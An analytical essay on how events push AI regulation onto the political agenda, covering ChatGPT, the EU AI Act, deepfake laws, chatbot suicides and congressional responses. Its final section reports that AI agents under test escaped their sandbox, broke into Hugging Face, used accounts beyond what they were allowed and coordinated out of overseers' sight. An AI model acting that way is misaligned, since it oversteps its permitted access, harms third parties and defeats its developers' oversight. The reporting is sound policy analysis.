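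The people harmed by the spill were divided over jobs. A coastal town in Louisiana might depend on both fishing and drilling, and the administration had stopped deepwater drilling for six months. Before the House passed the CLEAR Act, two Democrats from Louisiana and Mississippi added an amendment to let drilling resume early, which Environment Texas complained about. In the Senate, Democrats Mary Landrieu of Louisiana and Mark Begich of Alaska opposed removing the liability limit, according to EESI (2010), an environmental policy institute. The 1990 Act had put its largest new costs on tanker owners, who could threaten a boycott but had far fewer voters behind them in the affected states. Even with Landrieu's and Begich's support, Reid would have needed Republican votes he did not have.

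The 1990 Act may have weakened the demand for another law. It already made BP responsible for the clean-up, and by 22 August 2010 BP had paid $399 million in economic claims, more than five times the liability limit the Senate was debating. Fishermen and hotel owners receiving cheques had less reason to campaign to change liability law than the victims of 1989, who faced separate, inadequate funds. The RESTORE Act, by contrast, offered all five Gulf states money without threatening any drilling jobs.

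## ChatGPT and the deepfake scandals, 2022 to early 2026

AI had harmed identifiable people for years before most legislators took an interest. By 2020 the American press had covered wrongful arrests, biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined the events mentioned in 63 AI strategy documents that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020. He classed technical advances, victories at games, military rivalry, adoption by industry and warnings from experts as "traditional" events, and scandals, disasters and protests as "transformative" ones. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96 percent of all mentions were of traditional events.

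So federal officials did respond to events, but mostly to those related to economic growth or competition with other countries. Schiff's definition of a focusing event is much looser than Birkland's, because it includes a computer's victory at a board game, which harms nobody. He also did all the coding himself. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, so the scandals may have affected legislators more than his figures suggest.

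Ethics came up in 57 of the documents, but Schiff found that officials seldom turned their ethical concerns into specific proposals. He suggests two reasons, both taken from Kingdon's criteria for whether a proposal survives: officials thought that engineers could fix some problems, such as weak privacy protection, and remedies for inequality went beyond what American policymakers would accept. If he is right, harm from AI should lead to law most easily where the remedy is narrow and technically simple.

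### ChatGPT as an event

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try on a web page. The release was sudden, and policymakers learned of it when the public did, but it fits Birkland's definition badly because it did little immediate harm and had no definable group of victims. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, nevertheless treat it as a focusing event that helped the largest technology companies gain power. It fits Kingdon's older definition better, because he included a policymaker's personal experience. Unlike a reactor accident, ChatGPT was something every legislator could experience directly, for example by asking it to write a speech.

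The best evidence of its effect on officials is a survey with one wave on each side of the release. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, questioned 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. Republicans moved most, from 43 to 68 percent, while support among Democrats rose from 75 to 84 percent. If both waves were simple random samples, the standard error of the overall change would be:

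√(0.56 × 0.44 / 524 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 504) ≈ 0.029

The rise of 0.18 is about six times that, so it probably isn't due to chance. But companies released several other prominent AI systems between the two waves, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and Hatz and colleagues accept that they can't rule out other influences.

Public concern rose at about the same time and stayed high. The Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and 52 percent in the summer of 2023. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) reports that the figure was again 52 percent in June 2026. This looks more like the lasting shift described by punctuated equilibrium theory than the brief alarm described by Downs, although a steady supply of new AI products may have kept concern high.

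Legislators also became more active. Hatz and colleagues report that members of Congress proposed 88 AI bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, but enacted only 14. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 173 pieces of federal legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI in 2019 and 2020, or about 87 a year. If the counts are comparable, the number of federal bills was flat until ChatGPT and then doubled within a year.

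*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles about AI in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary finding is that academics steered the discussion while politicians stayed relatively silent.

### The European rules on general-purpose models

The European Union already had a large bill under way, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. The bill regulated AI by its use, so software for screening job applicants would face strict rules but a spam filter would not. This left a gap for general-purpose models (also called foundation models), such as the one behind ChatGPT, which other companies can build into thousands of different products.

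Writers disagree about how much ChatGPT changed the Act. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), ChatGPT caught European policymakers "off-guard" and led to significant adjustments. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, replies that the gap was well known. His employer, the Future of Life Institute, had pointed it out in August 2021, and two governments had taken it up while chairing the Council, where the member states negotiate. In his view, ChatGPT made the problem "politically impossible to ignore".

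Uuk has a stake in this account because his institute lobbied for these rules, but the dates support it. The Council adopted a text with provisions on general-purpose AI six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the provisions to have been a response. OpenAI had also sent EU officials a paper in September 2022 arguing against a proposal to label systems like its own as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, which summarises a *Time* investigation.

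The table shows how the rules developed. Its later rows draw on press releases from the Council of the EU (*Council of EU*, 2022) and the European Parliament (*AI Act* and *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some high-risk requirements would apply when a system could end up in a high-risk use, but only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act |
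| May 2023 | Parliament committees' position | Developers of foundation models must assess and reduce risks and register their models; those that generate content must also disclose this and summarise the copyrighted data they used |
| December 2023 | Agreement | All developers must provide documentation and a summary of training data; those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, report serious incidents and keep them secure |

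The Council had postponed the hard decisions, while the final law placed duties directly on the companies that develop the models, regardless of how customers use them. ChatGPT therefore seems to have made the rules much stronger, but not to have put the subject on the agenda. Uuk notes that in 2022 France had already proposed treating these models separately.

Goldmann and Plümer studied parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024, as summarised in CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They found that the Parliament's main narratives about AI, such as the belief that governments can control it through coordinated regulation, stayed largely the same after ChatGPT. The bill's text could still change a lot, because members who already believed in regulating AI did not need a new argument to extend the bill to a product that everybody was talking about.

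In the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to regulate their own foundation models through codes of conduct. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes in *Byte by byte* (2023) a push by large technology companies to weaken the rules. Talks stalled, and Data Protection Report's *The EU's AI Act the position is agreed* (2023) records doubts about whether negotiators could finish before Spain's Council presidency ended in December 2023 or before the European elections of June 2024. They reached agreement on 9 December, just over a year after ChatGPT's release. Developers still had binding duties, but could show compliance by following a code of practice.

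The law also created a lasting organisation, the Commission's AI Office, which by July 2026 had more than 125 staff, according to Uuk, and 60 independent experts to advise on the most capable models. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

### New institutions in Washington and London

The United States and Britain had no comparable bill in progress, and their governments responded to ChatGPT mainly with measures that needed no new legislation.

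President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. It used the 1950 Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. It also gave federal agencies a long list of guidance to write. Some of that guidance built on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun before ChatGPT.

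Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal it, and President Trump did so on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. In another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. The election had opened a political window for the order's opponents, who could act quickly because they did not need Congress. The AI Safety Institute, which the government had announced two days after Biden's order, survived, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

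Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and campaigners in late 2023. The report that followed in May 2024 recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data did not become law. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked Schumer to hold the meetings in public, partly blame the secrecy, because the press and public learned little about the proposals. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning the negotiations. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since public hearings after the Deepwater Horizon spill did not produce a drilling law either.

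The lack of an agreed proposal was probably a greater obstacle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most powerful AI systems. But *Time* reported a month later that his company had lobbied to weaken the European rules (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). Members of Congress had many competing ideas. Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), in *Governance at a Crossroads*, analysed 150 AI-related bills from the 2023–2024 Congress.

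The British government decided in March 2023 not to propose a general AI law. In April it announced a taskforce on foundation models, modelled on its Covid-19 vaccine taskforce, with an initial £100 million. On 1 and 2 November it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. The institute has since reported funding of £66 million a year. The government that took office in 2024 kept the institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. That government had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but by early 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

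### California's second attempt

California came closer to regulating these developers by statute. In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over serious harm. The legislature passed the bill in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

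Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they published in June, recommended policies based on the principle of "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. Wiener had already introduced a smaller bill, SB 53, and he expanded it after the report. Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or a way to shut models down. Both bills used the threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's executive order, so the threshold outlasted the order.

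The second bill required less of companies than the first, and Anthropic, one of the largest developers, endorsed it. The experts' report also gave the governor a reason to sign. No AI accident explains the bill's success, which resembles the slow softening up that Kingdon described in the policy stream more than a response to an event. Wiener introduced SB 1047 fourteen months after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the attention ChatGPT attracted lasted a long time. The prediction that windows close within months fits this case badly, unless the later release of more powerful models opened new ones.

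### Deepfakes and the laws that followed

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a person, made or altered with AI. Unlike the release of ChatGPT, sexual deepfakes have identifiable victims. In October 2023, girls at schools in Aledo, Texas, and Westfield, New Jersey, discovered that boys had used AI to make nude pictures of them from ordinary photographs. One of the Texas girls was 14. Senator Ted Cruz said Snapchat took nearly nine months to remove her pictures and did so only after his office intervened.

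Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, eight months after the school cases. The Senate passed it that December, but the House ran out of time. The two senators reintroduced it in January 2025, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. It also gave platforms a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

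The bill came after the school cases, but its main provisions were not new. Members of Congress had been proposing to criminalise sharing real intimate images since 2016, and Virginia had extended its own ban to deepfakes in 2019. The removal process resembles the one that American copyright law has had since 1998. The sponsors combined these parts and applied them to a new kind of image. Meta, Snap and X supported the bill. Civil liberties groups warned that people could use removal requests to suppress lawful speech, but had little influence on the vote.

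Sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift, a much more famous victim, had less effect on federal law. Users spread them on X in late January 2024, and one post received more than 45 million views before X removed it. Within a week, four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. Representative Joseph Morelle had already introduced a House bill with a similar right to sue in 2023. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The images of Swift may have helped the Take It Down Act by making the subject familiar, but its sponsors mainly presented it as a law to protect teenagers.

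The next scandal involved many more people. In late December 2025, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and British and European regulators opened investigations. The US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January 2026.

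British ministers had an unusually well-prepared measure. In June 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create such images, but the government had not yet brought the offence into force. Within days of the scandal, it promised to do so. It also moved ahead with a ban it had announced in December, before the scandal, on tools designed to undress people in pictures.

During negotiations in 2026, EU legislators added a ban on sexual deepfakes to a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the ban covers AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026. The same law that introduced this narrow ban postponed the AI Act's broader duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. A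 2024 directive had already required member states to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, but the new ban extended to the AI systems that produce them.

### Deaths of young chatbot users

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The case became widely known in October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243 in January 2025 to regulate such "companion" chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it.

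In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. SB 243, which was introduced after the Setzer case, was already well advanced by then, and Newsom signed it on 13 October, 48 days after the Raine lawsuit. Such events are hard to date because each death became a public event only when the family went to court, just as thalidomide became a public event in the United States only through a newspaper story.

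SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to tell people that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must give reminders every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. Legislators had dropped a section against reward techniques that keep users engaged. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging suicide. He feared that it could amount to a general ban for minors.

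### Alarm and injury compared

The table sets the events with identifiable victims beside the laws that people have credited to them.

| Event | Law | What existed before the event |
|---|---|---|
| School deepfakes, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Earlier bills and state laws on intimate images, but not this bill |
| Images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | None at federal level by early 2026 | A House bill with a right to sue |
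| Setzer lawsuit, October 2024 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | Not this bill |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | California's SB 243, October 2025 | The bill itself |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | EU ban, applying from December 2026 | A bill to amend the AI Act, without the ban |

General alarm about AI mostly led to institutes, summits, reports and an executive order, while injuries to particular people led to statutes with a few specific duties or prohibitions. One likely reason is that the remedy for a specific injury is more obvious. A parent whose daughter appears in a fake nude picture wants a website to take it down, and legislators can write that requirement into a bill. Someone alarmed by ChatGPT might want a licensing agency, copyright payments, a ban on large models or more research money.

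Cost also matters, because large platforms already removed many intimate images, so a 48-hour deadline for removal threatened their business much less than compulsory audits would have threatened AI developers. Child protection also appeals to politicians who oppose most regulation of AI. When President Trump called in December 2025 for a federal law to override state AI laws, he exempted those on child safety. This fits Schiff's suggestion that narrow, technically simple remedies are adopted most easily.

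The two kinds of event also differed in how expensive the remedies were and how strongly companies opposed them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having victims. Some cases also do not fit the pattern. The images of Taylor Swift had an identifiable victim and enormous publicity, and a bill followed within days, but no federal law had resulted two years later. SB 53 imposed binding duties on AI developers even though its supporters could cite no injury.

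The EU's rules for AI models are the clearest exception. They are broad, binding and backed by fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, although legislators had no victims of ChatGPT to cite. The EU was already considering a bill when ChatGPT appeared, and its legislators had a deadline for finishing it. The US and the UK had neither, which may explain more of the difference between their responses and the EU's than the kind of event does.

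## The agent break-ins of 2026 and how they reached the political agenda

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, code and data for other AI developers. An agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each step. These agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment, and they went outside it to look for answers. A few members of Congress reacted within days, but the broadest reaction came seven weeks later, after a researcher at a different company resigned.

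### From July to September

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and widened their access over the next two days, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident".

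On 28 July OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the break-in. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests, the first in April, according to *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* in Becker's Hospital Review. Gizmodo reported that by 10 August House Democrats were also citing an incident at Meta.

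On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, published a 91-page analysis the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Their findings still made the incident look much larger. Earlier accounts had suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 did, and about 1,200 traded messages on an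 unauthorised message board.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their work "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, publicly agreed with him. Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging slower AI development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with Amodei. AI-related shares fell worldwide on the following Monday.

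### An awkward fit with Birkland's definition

The July break-in qualifies as a potential focusing event, but it meets some of Birkland's conditions only weakly.

The break-ins were sudden for everyone in politics but less so inside OpenAI, where a team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. A company can more easily blame chance for an accident that gave no warning, and OpenAI gave up that defence when it published its report. The companies also chose when to announce the break-ins, much as a newspaper chose when Americans would hear about thalidomide.

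Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". Within three weeks it looked less unusual, because Anthropic had found similar behaviour by its own models going back to April. If companies keep reporting such incidents every few weeks, officials will start to track how many there are, and that count will become an indicator in Kingdon's sense.

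The damage was modest. The agents took limited private data and some passwords and keys, and OpenAI said its customers were unaffected. The break-in meets Birkland's condition on harm only because that condition also covers events that reveal the possibility of greater harm. OpenAI made this argument itself when it called the incident a "warning shot". But someone who thinks the agents were only cheating on a test, and that Hugging Face caught them, may see no larger danger, and the break-in left no visible damage, such as an oiled beach or a ruined reactor, to change that person's mind.

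The condition on victims is the hardest to meet. The harm fell mainly on one company, Hugging Face, and in the joint announcement Delangue thanked OpenAI for its help and called for open collaboration on safety. Developers who use Hugging Face might have formed a community of interest, but most had lost nothing they could point to. The larger harm people feared would fall on everybody, so no particular group had a reason to speak for its victims. Nobody could campaign over this incident as Megan Garcia had over her son's death.

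Policymakers and the public learned of the break-in together, from company announcements, so no regulator had time to interpret it privately first. Unlike a tanker's crew, who know within minutes that their ship has run aground, OpenAI did not connect its agents with Hugging Face until about a week after the attack. In a letter of 31 July on the website of the House Homeland Security Democrats (2026), a subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, complained that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice the activity as it happened. The delay also meant that the facts came out piecemeal over seven weeks, which kept the story in the news but gave the public no single day of shock.

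### Counting the attention

The table lists the main steps and what members of Congress did soon after each. Its sources are WLRN, Becker's Hospital Review, the members' letters, and the news reports discussed below.

| Step | Reaction in Congress |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's admission, 21 July | The AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July; Senator Amy Klobuchar promises a bill, 30 July; Ogles and Ramirez ask for a briefing, 31 July |
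| Incidents at Anthropic and Meta, known by 10 August | Three letters from House Democrats on 10 August, with 29, 22 and 20 signatures |
| Reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood, 26 August | Representative Greg Casar calls OpenAI's written answers "insufficient" |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September | Letters or requests to OpenAI from three senators; a Senate investigation; the Stop Rogue AI Act announced, 9 September |
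| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Two senators ask for a vote on their existing bill; ten House members ask for legislation |

Excluding Casar's follow-up, members sent four letters in the seven weeks before the resignation and five letters or requests in the week after it. The count is incomplete because it covers only what members published or reporters obtained. The three August letters had more signatures (71, many probably from the same people) than the five September letters or requests (15).

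The more important change in September was that the lawmakers writing now included Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chaired a subcommittee and could call a hearing himself. Casar and his co-signers belonged to the House minority and could not, so they had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule public hearings with the companies' chief executives, in a letter that Representative Casar's office (2026) published. On 10 September Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, while the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, as ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported.

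Hearings are a poor measure here because Congress was in recess for most of August. Some of September's activity would have happened without any new event, because members were returning to Washington.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll offers a reading on each side of the September events. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society in the poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36 percent in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's had about as many, and both were simple random samples, the standard error of the change would be:

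√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019

The rise of 0.03 is about one and a half times that, so chance could easily explain it. The news had reached most people, since 69 percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Many had probably made up their minds earlier. Pew's measure of concern was already at 52 percent in June, before the public knew of any break-in.

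Other polls from the autumn found widespread concern, but each was a single reading, so they can't show how opinion changed over the summer. In a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Support for a pause in development was 58 percent on the left and 44 percent on the right, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). That gap is modest by American standards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, 64 percent told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

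### The resignation or the incidents?

People close to the Senate negotiations told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a bipartisan bill, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Klobuchar, the Republican Ted Cruz, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune negotiated the bill.

Coxon's resignation may have hurried the AI bill along or changed its contents, but it did not start the work. On 30 July, 40 days before the resignation, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance an AI bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week.

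Members of Congress who gave written reasons mostly cited the incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and described the incidents as "warning shots". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wrote of "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act cited the incident involving Hugging Face. They announced their bill the day after Coxon resigned, which was probably too soon for them to have conceived it in response to him.

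Written reasons are not always the real ones, though. A documented break-in is safer to cite in an official letter than one man's prediction, even if the prediction is what first caught the writer's attention. Several of the ten also had bills to promote. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already unveiled the Frontier Act, which would require audits of AI developers, and Ted Lieu was a sponsor of the kill-switch bill. According to his office, Lieu linked that bill to OpenAI's admission the week it came out. Kingdon's followers would expect policy entrepreneurs to tie their bills to events in this way.

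The argument that the resignation put the issue on the political agenda rests on how widely concern spread afterward. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals that week. One policy adviser told the newspaper that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher. Hawley's letter cited the Anthropic researchers' warnings as well as the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

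Coxon, who had worked in the industry, used the year's break-ins to argue that American laboratories could now more plausibly agree to slow down (Euronews, 2026). He offered an interpretation but revealed nothing new about either company, as the journalist Ian Krietzberg complained to Fortune (2026). Herweg and her colleagues would call someone in this role a problem broker.

In the same week, on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter about new evidence that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their work. Hawley told OpenAI that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted his investigation, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI was also emailing congressional offices that week to ask for safety legislation. Counting letters or bills cannot separate these causes.

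Both the break-ins and the resignation were probably needed to put the issue on the political agenda. By early September the incidents had led to letters, the kill-switch bill and private negotiations in the Senate, mainly among members who already worked on AI. Coxon's warning reached many more members, but without the break-ins it would have been the kind of prediction experts had been making for years.

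### Trump, Johnson and the calendar

By mid-September Congress had a recognised problem and several proposals. It lacked support from the two people best placed to stop a bill.

President Trump wrote on 14 September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He also said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and that AI and data centres would drive more economic development than oil or the internet. The same day he said that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The argument about existing powers could hold even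 if the danger was real, so it gave Republicans who were worried about AI another reason to wait.

Johnson accepted that AI was "serious" but wanted the companies to restrain themselves. "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", he said on 15 September, in remarks quoted in WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. He opposed a moratorium because he said it would lose the United States its edge over China, with serious consequences for national security. He had also said Congress should not rush AI legislation.

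After Three Mile Island, nuclear utility executives chose to pay for their own inspectors, which is a precedent for part of Johnson's argument and an answer to Trump's question. But the utilities shared a reputation and had a regulator watching them, whereas an AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. Johnson's warning about China applies much better to a moratorium than to the audits and safety tests that Senate negotiators were discussing. Thune, also a Republican, said Congress could guard against the gravest threats without harming America's position in the race.

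Both sides could cite public opinion. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping it, but that most also thought the country must develop AI faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose which should come first, 73 percent chose safe and responsible development and 23 percent chose staying ahead.

The approaching midterm elections helped the opponents. OpenAI's admission came 105 days before the elections of 3 November, whereas Congress had more than six months between the Deepwater Horizon explosion and the 2010 election. Johnson cancelled the votes planned for 17 September, so the House left a day early for a recess that would last until after the election. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote on 16 September that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially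 shut". The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The first of these reports came about eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, which fits the prediction that policy windows close within months.

### The elections and a different kind of window

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

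The exit poll is weak evidence that voters were responding to the break-ins, because its question joined two subjects. People who live near data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, worry about electricity prices, water supplies and noise. Someone who voted to keep a data centre out of town may never have heard of Hugging Face. The 56 percent could consist of 50 percent who were thinking of power bills and 6 percent who were thinking of rogue agents, or the reverse.

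Other evidence suggests that data centres mattered a good deal to voters. They passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them, and about 60 percent had supported limits on new ones in a September Associated Press poll. The two concerns also overlap. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned mainly against local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development.

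The figure also does not show which way AI moved anyone's vote, or how much it mattered compared with prices or immigration. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms, so the Democrats' gains can be explained without AI. Crowell & Moring's claim that concern about AI played a "seminal role" in the elections is stronger than this evidence supports.

Although the poll was ambiguous, it could still change the national mood in Kingdon's sense, because many officials now believed that voters wanted action on AI. Lau and colleagues call the result an apparent mandate.

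The window that closed in September was a problem window. Advocates had to persuade leaders who disagreed with them that the break-ins revealed a danger and that their bills would reduce it. The elections opened a political window by replacing some of those leaders. From January 2027, when the new Congress meets, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and issue the subpoenas. Whether or not another agent escapes, they can promote the same bills as a response to what voters asked for and use the break-ins as supporting evidence.

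The change of argument also changes who has influence. In September, when Republicans controlled both chambers, a House Democrat needed a Republican partner to have any chance of a vote. By late November, Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act and was prepared to advance it without Obernolte. New members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53. But the Democrats were already divided. Some wanted a select committee on AI with subpoena power, while several incoming chairs lobbied against one to protect their own committees' authority.

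Trump remains president after the midterms and can veto whatever the new majority passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. Ending debate on an ordinary Senate bill takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats have.

Attention had also begun to shift before the new members arrived. In November a scandal involving the chip maker Nvidia turned much of Congress's interest in AI towards exports to China. More than two dozen House members from both parties still formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. The caucus plans, among other things, to quickly assess the causes of the next AI malfunction and advise Congress on how to respond.

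## What governments, companies and funders did after the 2026 break-ins

Congress passed no AI safety law between OpenAI's admission in July 2026 and early December. The Trump administration relied on voluntary agreements, California enacted several laws, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Some of this had been under way for months before the break-ins. A proposal that legislators published in June can't be a response to an event in July, although the event may have changed its text or its chances of passing.

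### The bills in Congress

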